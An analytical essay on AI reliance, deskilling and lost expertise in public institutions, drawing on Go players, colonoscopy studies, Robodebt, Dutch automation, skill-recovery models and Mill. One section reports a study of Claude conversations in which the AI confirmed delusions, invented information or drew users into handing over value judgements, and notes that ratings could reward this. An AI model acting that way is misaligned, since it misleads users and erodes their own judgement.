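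People can misjudge their skills in either direction. The participants in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* overrated their performance, while experts who worry about deskilling may report losses that a test wouldn't find. Surveys can also miss changes in behaviour. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that surveys since ChatGPT's release have found little or no rise in the share of high-school students who admit to cheating with AI, even though the records show students spending much less time on the problems a chatbot could solve.

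In a much-publicised study by Kosmyna and colleagues, 54 people wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. The chatbot users showed less connected brain activity while writing, and in the first session 83 per cent of them couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. But people have no particular reason to remember sentences they didn't write, so these results don't necessarily mean that the chatbot users lost any skill. Only 18 people returned for the session in which participants switched conditions, and other researchers have since published a critique of the analysis.

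### Why professional Go players got better

The best evidence that people can become more skilled because of an AI that far surpasses them comes from the board game Go. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning with what it would have been after the program's preferred move. The professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016. Professionals also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became better.

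This is a before-and-after comparison, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the Polish study. It also uses an AI to judge quality, so a player who memorised openings the AI rates highly would score better even if she didn't understand them. But the improvement is hard to dismiss, because the researchers had decades of earlier games to compare it with and the players made these moves without help.

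Much of the difference between Go players and the students in Bastani's trial comes from the rules of Go. A professional can't consult a program during a tournament, so she benefits from it only if she learns something beforehand. She can choose a move, see which one the program ranks highest, and play out both to find out why hers was worse. Colonoscopy AI gives doctors almost nothing to study. It puts a marker on the screen, often before the doctor can decide for herself, and doesn't explain what triggered the marker.

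| | What the user gets | Does she have to perform without the AI? | Effect on unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Go players | Better moves and the play that follows from them | Yes, in every tournament | Improved |
| Students with a restricted tutor | Support with doing the work | Yes, in the exam | Little or no harm |
| Students with unrestricted GPT-4 | Complete answers on request | Yes, in the exam | Worse |
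| Experienced doctors with colonoscopy AI | A marker on the screen | Yes, on some days or after its removal | Disputed |

The students with unrestricted access also had an exam ahead of them, so knowing that they would have to work alone wasn't enough to make them study. Professional Go players, by contrast, already know how to practise, and their income depends on it. Denton and colleagues note that computer tutors improved learning before generative AI, and that early evidence suggests chatbots can too if their designers make students do the work. But they also note that many students haven't yet learned to judge when to rely on help.

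These findings suggest that a referee would learn more from an appeals tool if she wrote her own ruling before comparing it with the AI's. However, everyone agrees on what counts as winning in Go, whereas most governance tasks lack an agreed measure of success. If the tool sometimes cited the wrong law, a careful referee could look up the statute and learn from the disagreement, but if it was slightly biased against claimants, she might adopt the bias by making the same comparison. Studying a machine's reasons improves human judgement only when the reasons are good, or when the person already knows enough to reject the bad ones. With a capable and faithful AI, the referee could learn as safely as a Go player does, but her agency would no longer need her to learn.

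### Handing over judgement

Someone can keep all her skills and still let an AI decide what she believes or values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. Anthropic researchers led the study. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

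By this definition, losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where she wants. Relying on a doctor's advice isn't disempowering either, as long as the advice serves what the patient cares about. So Sharma and colleagues were measuring something different from the other researchers.

Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for three patterns:

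- **Distorted beliefs.** The AI confirms a delusion or invents information. This was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300.
- **Distorted value judgements.** The user relies on the AI to say what is right or wrong. Severe cases were rarer, but still more common than one in 10,000.
- **Distorted actions.** The user leaves decisions that depend on her values to the AI, for example by sending the messages it writes word for word. Severe cases were again between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

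Signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message she had sent, were rarer still. Sharma and colleagues found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and involving actions in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, since most people who regret following advice don't go back and tell the chatbot.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. People therefore seem most likely to hand over their judgement where values matter most, as they do in setting a government's aims. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average, so a company that trained its AI on user ratings alone could unintentionally make the problem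 worse. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who left ratings might explain that.

The rates depend on the judgement of another AI, Claude Opus 4.5, which classified the conversations on a four-level scale. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard because a one-level difference can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether people who hand over a decision once go on to do it regularly.

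Sharma and colleagues give an example that applies directly to government. A woman values a forest that a development project would clear. She could write her own comment for the public consultation, but she is short of time and asks an AI to write it. If the AI's version misstates her position and she sends it anyway, the officials running the consultation will attribute to her a view she doesn't hold, and they won't be able to tell this from the comment.

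## What happens when public institutions hand over their know-how, and can they rebuild it?

A public institution can lose knowledge even if none of its staff forget anything. Suppose three of the twenty caseworkers in a benefits office know why it stopped accepting a certain kind of evidence ten years ago, and none of them passes this on. If ten of the twenty leave at random, there is about a one in ten chance that all three will be gone. If fifteen leave, the chance is about four in ten. The real chances are probably higher, because the longest-serving staff usually retire first and are the most likely to remember the reason.

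### How an institution forgets

Files tend to record what an institution decided but not why. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which is about software teams, cites two older ideas that explain why a handover document rarely solves this problem. Cohen and Levinthal argued that an organisation can absorb new knowledge only if it already has related knowledge, so a newcomer may read the whole file without understanding it. Szulanski found three bigger obstacles to spreading knowledge inside organisations than unwillingness to share: uncertainty about which parts of a practice make it work, recipients who lack the background, and a poor relationship between the two sides.

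Some knowledge also depends on several people working in an institution at the same time. Social Europe uses the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of tacit knowledge that a community holds through its relationships. For example, an official who spots a problem in a budget can do much less about it after the departure of a colleague who could get a minister to care.

Institutions normally replace the expertise of departing staff by training juniors, but junior posts are often cut first because AI can match their output most easily. The loss doesn't show up in output figures, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the institution could still work without the system in five years. In Catrinescu's simulated firm, staff capacity for work that the AI can't do falls by two-fifths by 2035, while output hardly changes. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations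 often discover the value of experienced people only when something breaks.

### From front-line officials to system designers

Governments automated large parts of their work long before chatbots existed. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how this changed two Dutch agencies. In the early decades of the first, which awarded student grants, officials knew many of the students and had wide discretion, which they didn't always use well. They might give a girl less because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused a grant to a student he had seen arriving by car.

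Dutch officials who assessed students' applications began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. By the early 1980s, they could only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in such detail that the agency no longer needed anyone to do it. Staff typed the forms into the computer, and a person considered a case only if the student objected. Nevada's referees, who sign rulings drafted by an AI, are in roughly the same position as the Dutch officials were in the early 1980s.

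Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why a driver had been speeding, and a driver who could show that a road sign was missing might get a lower fine. After that, a camera recorded the car, and a central agency sent out a fixed fine without human involvement and with no allowance for a missing sign. The old system required considerable legal expertise because every offence needed a legal judgement, whereas the new agency's staff entered data and checked addresses.

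Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion had moved to the people who designed the systems. When a term in the law was vague, the designers chose one meaning and the software applied it to every case. A court later rejected the way the designers of the student-grant system had interpreted a rule on travel expenses. A front-line official who misread the rule would have affected only his own cases.

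The change also brought gains. The computer's decisions did not depend on who could sew, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in similar agencies that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. They limit their account to large agencies that apply detailed if-then rules, and leave open whether it fits teaching, nursing or policing. Language models could extend it to less rigid areas of law. But whereas a programmer who wrote the travel-expenses rule could say what it was, a language model may interpret a vague term the same way in thousands of cases without any person having chosen that interpretation.

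Goldsmith and Yang (2025) are more optimistic. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, they argue that AI shifts discretion rather than removing it, and can give officials more time for difficult cases. One example is SALER, which flags irregularities in public purchasing in the Spanish region of Valencia. Civil servants treat its alerts as starting points and can override them. Goldsmith and Yang chose their examples to illustrate this possibility, so the examples don't show how common it is. The two accounts are compatible, because SALER leaves decisions to officials, while the Dutch systems made the decisions.

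*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public services benefit from employing people with different moral outlooks. Some are strict, others are lenient, and a few will question an instruction or blow the whistle. An agency would lose that variety if the same AI did all their jobs, although having people who object helps only if somebody listens to them.

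### Robodebt: who saw the error?

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments that people had supposedly not been entitled to. It compared the income people had reported with their tax records, without using advanced AI. The error came from a method called income averaging. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, and the scheme sends her a debt notice. She then has to prove the debt is wrong.

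Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. The official inquiry published its findings in the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023).

Anyone who had dealt with casual workers' claims could have spotted the flaw in averaging, and many officials did:

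- **2014.** Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was unlawful, as InQld (2023) reports. In the Department of Human Services, which developed the scheme, two officials had reservations because nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts. According to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, one of them felt under time pressure to push it forward anyway.
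- **2016.** By about September, a general manager knew that the scheme was applying averaging to more people than intended, as she later told the inquiry (The New Daily (2022)).
- **2017.** Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, retired in July after managers had ignored her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people (The Canberra Times). In August, the department resumed averaging after a pause. The public service commissioner later found that its head knew, or ought to have known, that the resulting debts might be inaccurate (The New Daily (2024)).

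The government kept raising debts on the basis of averaging alone until November 2019. The inquiry attributed little of this to ignorance. It found that the department's head knew the original proposal was misleading but stayed silent, because the minister wanted the scheme and it couldn't deliver the planned savings without averaging. Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that in-house lawyers were "compromised", and in September 2017 one legal team sought advice that would justify averaging. SBS reports a separate finding that senior leaders were intimidating and that staff who criticised the scheme were seen as delaying government policy. Some officials also deceived others. Australia's anti-corruption commission, NACC (2026), found that one had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while the Cabinet proposal was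 being prepared.

Robodebt is mainly a case of ignored expertise. Australia had lawyers who knew the law and a compliance officer who knew how people's earnings varied, whereas Arkansas had nobody on its staff who could explain its home-care algorithm. More experts would probably have made little difference in Australia. The Dutch tax authority also had expert advice in the childcare-benefits affair, in which it wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, wrote a memo in 2017 advising that the agency had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on it.

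Automation still mattered in Australia because it removed the stage at which front-line staff could act on what they knew. A compliance officer who examined a discrepancy before raising a debt could decide not to raise it, but once the system raised debts by itself, she could only complain to managers. A parliamentary report quoted on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) describes how staff could not remove a disabled client's case from the automated process.

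An agency may also lose expertise that its managers ignore. Macdonald reports that some officials who felt silenced left the public service, as Gailmard and Patty's model would predict for people who can no longer influence policy. An agency could therefore keep using an AI with the wrong aims even if its experts detected the problem, particularly if the AI's errors saved money.

### Do officials trust algorithms too much?

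*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that did not support a common explanation of such failures, that officials believe whatever a computer tells them. Participants made a decision after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. If they trusted algorithms too much, they should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert, but they didn't in the first experiment (605 people) or in the two that followed.

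The second experiment, with 904 people, also tested whether people follow advice selectively. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction that matched a stereotype about the group it concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the human. But this pattern disappeared when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that the childcare-benefits affair, which was then in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness might fade as people forget the affair.

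These results are good evidence against the idea that people trust advice more because it comes from a computer. They don't show that officials check AI advice carefully enough, because people might trust human experts too much as well. The participants also made a hypothetical decision, whereas a referee may see hundreds of correct drafts before a faulty one. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters made less effort when their AI was better, which suggests that people also stop checking because it is seldom worth the effort.

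### What outsourcing to consultants shows

Governments have also handed work to outside consultants. When a ministry asks a consulting firm to design a policy, it gets the document, but the consultants do the thinking and take most of the experience with them. In 2020 Lord Agnew, then a minister in Britain's Cabinet Office, complained that heavy use of consultants "infantilises" the civil service by depriving talented officials of the most challenging work. Mazzucato and Collington make a similar case at length in *The Big Con* (2023).

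There is limited evidence that relying on consultants erodes the skills of public institutions. *The Impact of Management Consultants on Public Service Efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 English hospital trusts over four years and found that trusts that spent more on consultants tended to be less efficient. This may partly be because struggling hospitals are more likely to hire consultants. The study also measured efficiency rather than the abilities of the hospitals' own managers, so it can't show that those managers lost skill. The evidence suggests that consultants often fail to leave an organisation more capable. It is plausible that they also make it less capable, but this is hard to prove.

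Dependence on AI could be worse than dependence on consultants. Consultants are expensive, which gives a ministry a reason to do routine work itself, and a cheap AI removes that reason. A ministry can also hire a consultant who knows its work, but it can't hire part of a model. Schmitz and Bryson add that a government could matter far less to its AI supplier than the supplier matters to it. The supplier might neglect security, go bankrupt or lose interest in the product, and a system that the government can't do without could be used to blackmail it.

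### How long does it take to rebuild?

After an organisation switches off an AI system that replaced some of its staff, it may be left with too few skilled people, missing tacit knowledge, and staff who no longer trust their own judgement. *AI Debris* (2026) calls these gaps "capability debris". Managers often assume instead that staff will regain their abilities on their own once the system is gone.

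There is no record yet of a government rebuilding skills it lost to AI, so the closest evidence comes from defence projects. Britain ordered its first three Astute-class nuclear submarines in 1997, after a long gap in submarine design during which the shipyard had lost most of its workforce. By 2009 the programme was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over budget. The builder had to bring in experts from Electric Boat, an American submarine company, and could do so because the United States had kept building submarines. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study by the research organisation RAND, attributes the trouble partly to lost skills in the industry and partly to the Ministry of Defence, which had handed more responsibility to its contractor and cut its own technical staff. New design software also caused delays, so lost expertise accounts for only part of the overrun.

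The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that even nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented" if designers stopped practising and training successors. Written designs would survive, but the judgement needed to use them might not. Their argument fits what happened in the 2000s, when the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret warhead material it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the experts had left. Problems with making Fogbank again cost about $69 million and delayed the work by at least a year.

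Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, later explained part of the difficulty. The original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The first producers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even complete notes on what they knew would have left it out. A benefits office could have the same problem if, say, its decisions had been fair partly because caseworkers chatted to claimants while filling in forms, and nobody had realised that the chats mattered.

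Engineers could test whether the new Fogbank worked, but a ministry that had to rebuild its ability to draft laws might wait years to find out whether its new drafters were any good.

### When would people stop using AI?

Several models from 2026 ask whether people who have come to rely on AI would ever go back. In the simplest, by Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, everyone does the same task. Work without AI is worth the person's skill, s, which runs from 0 to 1. Work with AI is worth b, whoever does it. Skill changes at a rate of

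λ(1 − s) without AI, and −λs with it

where λ sets how quickly people learn and forget. From time to time, each person compares her results with someone else's and tends to copy whoever is doing better.

A population of experts will adopt AI only if b is above 1, meaning that the AI beats an expert. Returning is harder. Someone who gives up AI after years of relying on it starts with almost no skill, so her results are poor and few people copy her. She may well go back to AI before she has relearned the task. The population returns only if the skill of such people, averaged over the time they hold out, is higher than b. If copying depends only weakly on results, that requires

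b < ρ/(1 + ρ)

where ρ is high when people relearn quickly compared with how often they switch. At a ρ of 0.4, the limit is 0.29, or 0.32 if results influence copying more strongly. So people who adopted an AI because it was better than an expert would keep using it even if its work became worth only half as much as an expert's.

The speed of relearning determines whether a population can return. Doubling it raises the limit from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect the limit, but it does affect how easily a temporary advantage leads to permanent dependence. In one simulation, b rose from 0.6 to 1.2 and later fell back, as might happen if a supplier offered low prices and then raised them. If people reconsidered their use of AI about once a week, a 15-week rise had no lasting effect, but after a 17-week rise every simulated population stayed dependent.

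*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) emphasises an effect that works against dependence. As more people use AI, their work becomes more alike and so less valuable, which makes working without AI more attractive. Dependence locks in only if the loss of skill outweighs this effect. The effect may limit dependence among novelists, but it would be weak in much of government, because benefits rulings are supposed to resemble one another. The paper also shows that average skill can mislead, because a population of uniformly mediocre people can have the same average as one with a few experts and many people who can't work without AI.

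In both models, people copy what works now without thinking ahead. An agency can plan ahead, because its head can order everyone to practise and accept poor results for a few years. In these models the skill would then return, so people stay trapped because they are unwilling to go through the transition.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are more pessimistic because they assume that people need some skill in order to learn more. Without AI, skill (H) then grows at a rate of

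α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)

where α is the speed of learning and the 0.01 allows for a little learning from scratch. The table compares this with Lambiotte's assumption. It shows how long an office would take to get back to half of full skill if it switched off its AI and everyone practised. The speed of learning is the same in both columns, and for illustration it is set so that an office with no skill needs two years under Lambiotte's assumption.

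| Skill left when practice resumes | Relearning doesn't need existing skill | Relearning needs existing skill |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 5% | 1.9 years | 7.9 years |
| None | 2.0 years | 13.2 years |

Park and colleagues call the loss nearly irreversible and estimate the recovery time as 1/(0.01α), or almost 290 years in this example. That estimate assumes that recovery continues at its initial speed. In their equation, however, regaining skill speeds up further recovery, so the recovery takes 13 years. This is still longer than most governments plan for. The table also suggests that the last fifth of an office's skill is worth much more than its size implies.

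Which column is more realistic probably depends on whether outsiders can teach the lost skills. Britain's submarine builders could learn from Americans, and a drafting office could learn from retired officials or a foreign ministry. If every country had handed over the same work to AI, no human experts would be left to teach it, although a capable AI might be a good teacher.

None of these models has strong evidence behind it. Lambiotte doesn't fit his to data. Park and colleagues estimate rates of forgetting from single comparisons, including the fall in detection rates among doctors performing colonoscopies in Poland, which may not have been a loss of skill. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) models a single user who can settle into either competence or dependence, largely based on how much she learned before she had the tool. Krakauer rates the evidence that both states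 are stable as moderate and indirect. The models are useful for showing what to measure, above all how fast people relearn, which researchers have studied much less than how fast they forget.

How much a slow recovery matters depends on why an institution wants its old skills back. If its AI fails for a month, rebuilding would take too long to help, so only people who are already in practice could fill in. If the institution discovers that its AI has the wrong aims, it might switch to a rival model, provided that the rival doesn't share the fault. Otherwise it might keep using an AI it knows is biased, because it can't stop deciding benefit claims for several years while caseworkers relearn the job. Australia avoided that choice because a government can stop collecting doubtful debts overnight. If the AI is capable and has the right aims, a government would want its old skills back only if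 it valued them for some reason other than better decisions.

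## If AI governed well, would any reason to stay expert remain?

If a benefits agency's AI is both capable and faithful, the agency doesn't need people to check the AI or stand in for it, and citizens don't need leverage over the state. Anyone who still wants people to be expert has to explain what expertise is good for besides better decisions.

### Mill's case against the good despot

In John Stuart Mill's time, people often said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good monarch were guaranteed. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill grants for the sake of argument that such a monarch would bring good laws, fair courts and light taxes. He points out that this concedes a lot, because the monarch would have to know what was happening in every branch of administration in every district, in a twenty-four-hour day. A capable AI might be able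 to do this, although no human could.

Mill objects to what a good despot does to the people he rules. His argument has five steps:

1. Apart from a few unusual people, nobody thinks hard about practical questions unless someone might act on the results.
2. Under a good despot, nobody acts on what ordinary people think about public affairs.
3. Most people therefore stop thinking about public affairs.
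4. People develop abilities by using them, and ordinary life gives them little chance to use these ones.
5. Improving the people is the most important part of good government, so a government that weakens them is a bad one even if it runs their affairs perfectly.

He expects the damage to be moral as well as intellectual, because people who do nothing for their country stop caring about it. Some learning would survive. Families would still run their own affairs, a few scholars would study for pleasure, and trainee officials would pick up rules of administration. Everyone else would understand government only superficially, as people who have never held a tool understand a craft.

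Parts of the chapter don't apply to a faithful AI. Mill warns that a mild despot leaves people too weak to resist a cruel successor, as he thinks Augustus left the Romans too weak to resist Tiberius, but the AI in this case stays faithful. He also argues that only the people affected can be trusted to guard their own interests. His example is a Parliament that meant well by working men but never looked at a strike from their side, whereas a capable and faithful AI would.

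It is also unclear whether such an AI would be a despot. Mill considers a king who allows a free press and elected councils. When public opinion eventually turns against one of his policies, he must either give way, which makes him a constitutional monarch, or come into conflict with his people. A faithful AI would give way, so people would keep a power to overrule it that the king's subjects lack. This weakens the second step but doesn't remove it. Someone who may overrule the AI, but knows that its advice is always better than her own ideas, has little more use for those ideas than the king's subject has for his.

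In the San Francisco experiment, people learned more when they were going to vote, which gives the first step some support. The fourth step has less support, because referendums seem to teach people little about the rest of politics.

Voting takes only a few minutes, and *Considerations on Representative Government* puts more weight on jury service and parish offices. Mill thought these duties made shopkeepers and clerks weigh other people's interests and give reasons that didn't depend on their own interests. His evidence is thin. He compares these men with those who had only worked behind a counter or a desk, and he infers the high standard of ordinary Athenians partly from the quality of the speeches orators gave them.

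### Could people develop the same abilities elsewhere?

Mill thought paid work couldn't replace public duty, because most of it was routine and people did it only to meet their daily needs. That may have been true of a clerk copying letters in 1861, but it is much less true of a head nurse today. Running a voluntary group is even closer to governing. Forty people who run a choir perform every governance task on a small scale, since they have to make rules, divide money, settle quarrels and choose between concerts that some of them will dislike.

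A choir can't teach its members how to decide for people who can't opt out. An unhappy singer can leave, but someone who loses a tax dispute still has to pay. A juror also has to be fair to strangers she may dislike, while choir members have chosen each other's company. So other pursuits could replace much of what Mill valued, but probably not all of it.

Recent work on moral judgement contains the same disagreement. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines *moral deskilling* as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea in 2015. In her view, as Hovd (2023) explains in *Tools of war and virtue*, people acquire moral skill from good examples, motivation and repeated practice in real situations. She doubts that someone who had only supervised autonomous weapons, and had never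 fought, would have any wisdom to offer the weapons. An official who had only watched an AI decide evictions might be equally unprepared to judge an eviction case.

Hovd replies that people bring virtues from the rest of their lives. His example is one of Vallor's own heroes, Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson had grown up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a Boy Scout and had been active in his church. Hovd adds that if only people with experience of war could judge it, no elected Congress could oversee an army.

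The second point is stronger than the first. One man's life story can't show where his courage came from, and some of the soldiers who took part in the massacre had presumably been scouts and churchgoers too. Another reply is that people might learn moral judgement purely by reasoning about it. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, calls Vallor's argument controversial for this reason, though the researchers expect to defend her conclusion.

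Hovd's reply also assumes that people still practise the virtues in the rest of their lives. If they asked an AI how to treat a dishonest friend or a dying parent, they would have fewer virtues to bring to public affairs. The study of conversations with Claude found that people were most likely to hand over their judgement on relationships and lifestyle. An AI government might therefore do little harm to people's character if they used AI for nothing else, but much more if they used it for everything.

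### What flawless work leaves undecided

While Mill and Vallor are concerned with what people become, *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) starts from what remains for people to do. Yao imagines an AI that carries out any task perfectly once someone has specified the goal, without errors, bias or breaches of privacy. But it has no authority to decide which goals to pursue, whose interests count or who must answer for the result. Such an AI could design a city's streets for faster traffic, safer walking or lower emissions, but someone would still have to choose between these and answer to the people who lost out.

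Yao lists five capacities that people need to stay responsible for work they have handed over. The examples in the last column apply them to benefits.

| Capacity | What it involves | Example in a benefits system run by AI |
|---|---|---|
| End-setting | Stating, questioning and revising the aims | Deciding whether speed, generosity or preventing fraud comes first |
| Reason-giving | Connecting a result to reasons that people can test | Explaining to a fruit picker why three months' pay counts as one month's income |
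| Contestability | Challenging a decision or its assumptions, with a real remedy | Bringing an appeal that can change the rule as well as the ruling |
| Refusal or revision | Leaving or redesigning the system without a hidden penalty | Choosing another procedure that doesn't take a year longer |
| Participation | Sharing in practices that teach people to judge | Arguing about a proposed rule at a public hearing |

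*Capacity dissolution* is the gradual loss of these capacities while the outputs continue. It differs from deskilling, because a referee who couldn't write a ruling herself, but could explain one, defend it and get it changed, would be deskilled without capacity dissolution. Conversely, an agency might employ highly skilled experts and offer a formal right of appeal, yet leave claimants with nobody who could tell them why a rule existed or how to change it. Yao describes a chain in which everyone assumes that somebody else still understands the work.

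This does not require everyone to become an expert. Yao compares it to electing representatives, which is democratic as long as citizens can still criticise, replace and organise around those representatives. People can safely forget how to do many routine tasks. Yao thinks the capacities are essential only where a system makes consequential decisions, others treat its output as evidence of human judgement, and the people affected need a way to get reasons for those decisions or have them changed.

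Under the strongest assumption, that the AI applies the agreed rules perfectly, an appeal against a single ruling would always fail on its merits, and so would a refusal based on fear of mistakes. Challenges would matter mainly as a way for people to say that the rule itself was wrong. End-setting would be the most important of the five capacities, and the other four would be useful mainly for helping people form, express and change their aims.

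### Suppose the AI also judged aims well

Yao's conclusion that people must set the aims follows largely from the setup of the case, which gives the AI no authority over aims. Yao acknowledges this and answers that an AI with such authority would be making political judgements rather than carrying out tasks. A defender of AI government could reply that an AI should make political judgements if it makes them well.

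Carrying out a task is also hard to separate from choosing its aims. Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. When earlier cases support several rules equally well, a judge has to choose between them by appealing to something like justice or good policy. The designers of the Dutch student-grant system made a small policy choice when they decided what a vague rule on travel expenses meant. An AI that applied vague laws perfectly would have to judge values well thousands of times a day, so Yao's flawless worker would already need to be good at judging aims.

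Suppose the AI knows what everyone in a town would want after careful thought, and recommends aims that suit them better than any they would have chosen. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) collects several theories that bear on whether this would give the AI a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if anyone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. By his standard, a kind AI that nobody could overrule would still dominate people.

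Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to AI. On his view, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They needn't understand its reasoning, because they can rely on its track record. But Rost notes that Raz applies this only where people can judge the authority's performance for themselves, which becomes difficult when the authority is far more capable than they are.

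These theories defend people's right to decide more than they give people a reason to be good at deciding. The townspeople could keep that right and still accept every recommendation, like the minister whose adviser was perfectly informed and faithful. Pettit's view requires a little more competence, because a power to overrule the AI is worth little if nobody knows how to use it.

A better reason for people to think about aims is that an AI can be faithful to a town only if its residents have aims of their own. Suppose residents are deciding whether to turn a car park into a public square. In the first year, they have views and the AI weighs them. After twenty years of excellent advice, they ask the AI what they want. It predicts their views, but those views came from its own earlier advice. It might still make them happy, but it would be following its own suggestions, so calling it faithful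 would no longer mean much.

Some aims may also not exist until people choose them. One town could reasonably prefer the square and another the car park, and neither would have made a mistake that a better adviser could correct. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, that there is no established science for deciding which goal a society should optimise for. Even a completely accurate AI prediction of the residents' choice would not commit them to anything.

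This reason holds even if the AI is perfect, but it doesn't justify much expertise. Residents would need to know how each option would affect them, what their neighbours would lose and what they cared about, but not planning law or how to drain a public square.

### Do people need to understand how they are governed?

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to participate in them and understand them. He uses *algocracy* to mean government organised around algorithms that limit how people can take part. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms makes participation and understanding harder, so it threatens the legitimacy of government even when it improves results. He doesn't think good results are enough, since judging decisions by results alone could justify cruelty to a witness if it made verdicts more accurate.

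Danaher's illustration is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space on a shelf. This is more efficient than grouping books with books, and the workers know that is the purpose, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks citizens should not be in this position with, for example, a system that selects taxpayers for investigation. They should be able to examine the factors behind its choices, though not every technical detail.

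Danaher himself acknowledges that algorithms might catch more tax evaders than officials do and might be less biased, so he doesn't recommend giving them up. People also already rely on experts to explain public decisions to them. Danaher answers that this is a compromise we should probably overcome if we can, but his answer is persuasive only if understanding is worth what we would give up for it.

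There is now a better reply to Danaher, who worried about systems that couldn't explain their results. A capable and faithful AI could give each taxpayer a true explanation in words she understood and answer her questions for as long as she liked, which no tax office has ever done. Some decisions might depend on more factors than anyone could keep in mind, but overall people might understand their government better than they do now. An explanation still wouldn't give them any part in the decision, so the demand for participation needs its own justification.

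### The case for letting the skill go

Keeping people involved can harm others. Suppose human referees got five more rulings wrong per hundred than the AI. If they heard a thousand appeals to maintain their judgement, about fifty more people would get the wrong result. Hospitals let student doctors practise on patients because future patients will need trained doctors. That reason wouldn't apply to referees if the AI were permanently capable and faithful, because no future claimant would need a trained one. Mill praised juries for improving jurors, but a defendant has good reason to care more about the verdict than about the jurors' improvement.

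Most people already live well without understanding the things they depend on. A patient who trusts a good surgeon is no worse off for being unable to operate on herself, and nobody thinks less of a commuter for not knowing how to build a bridge. It isn't obvious why administering housing benefit should be different. Much of this work is tedious, and many officials would surely be glad to spend the time on something else.

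If 50 million adults each spent 50 hours a year learning about government, that would take 2.5 billion hours, roughly what 1.5 million full-time workers work in a year. At £10 an hour, that time is worth £25 billion. With a faithful AI governing, the learning would improve almost no decisions, and people could use those hours to look after their children, make music or sleep.

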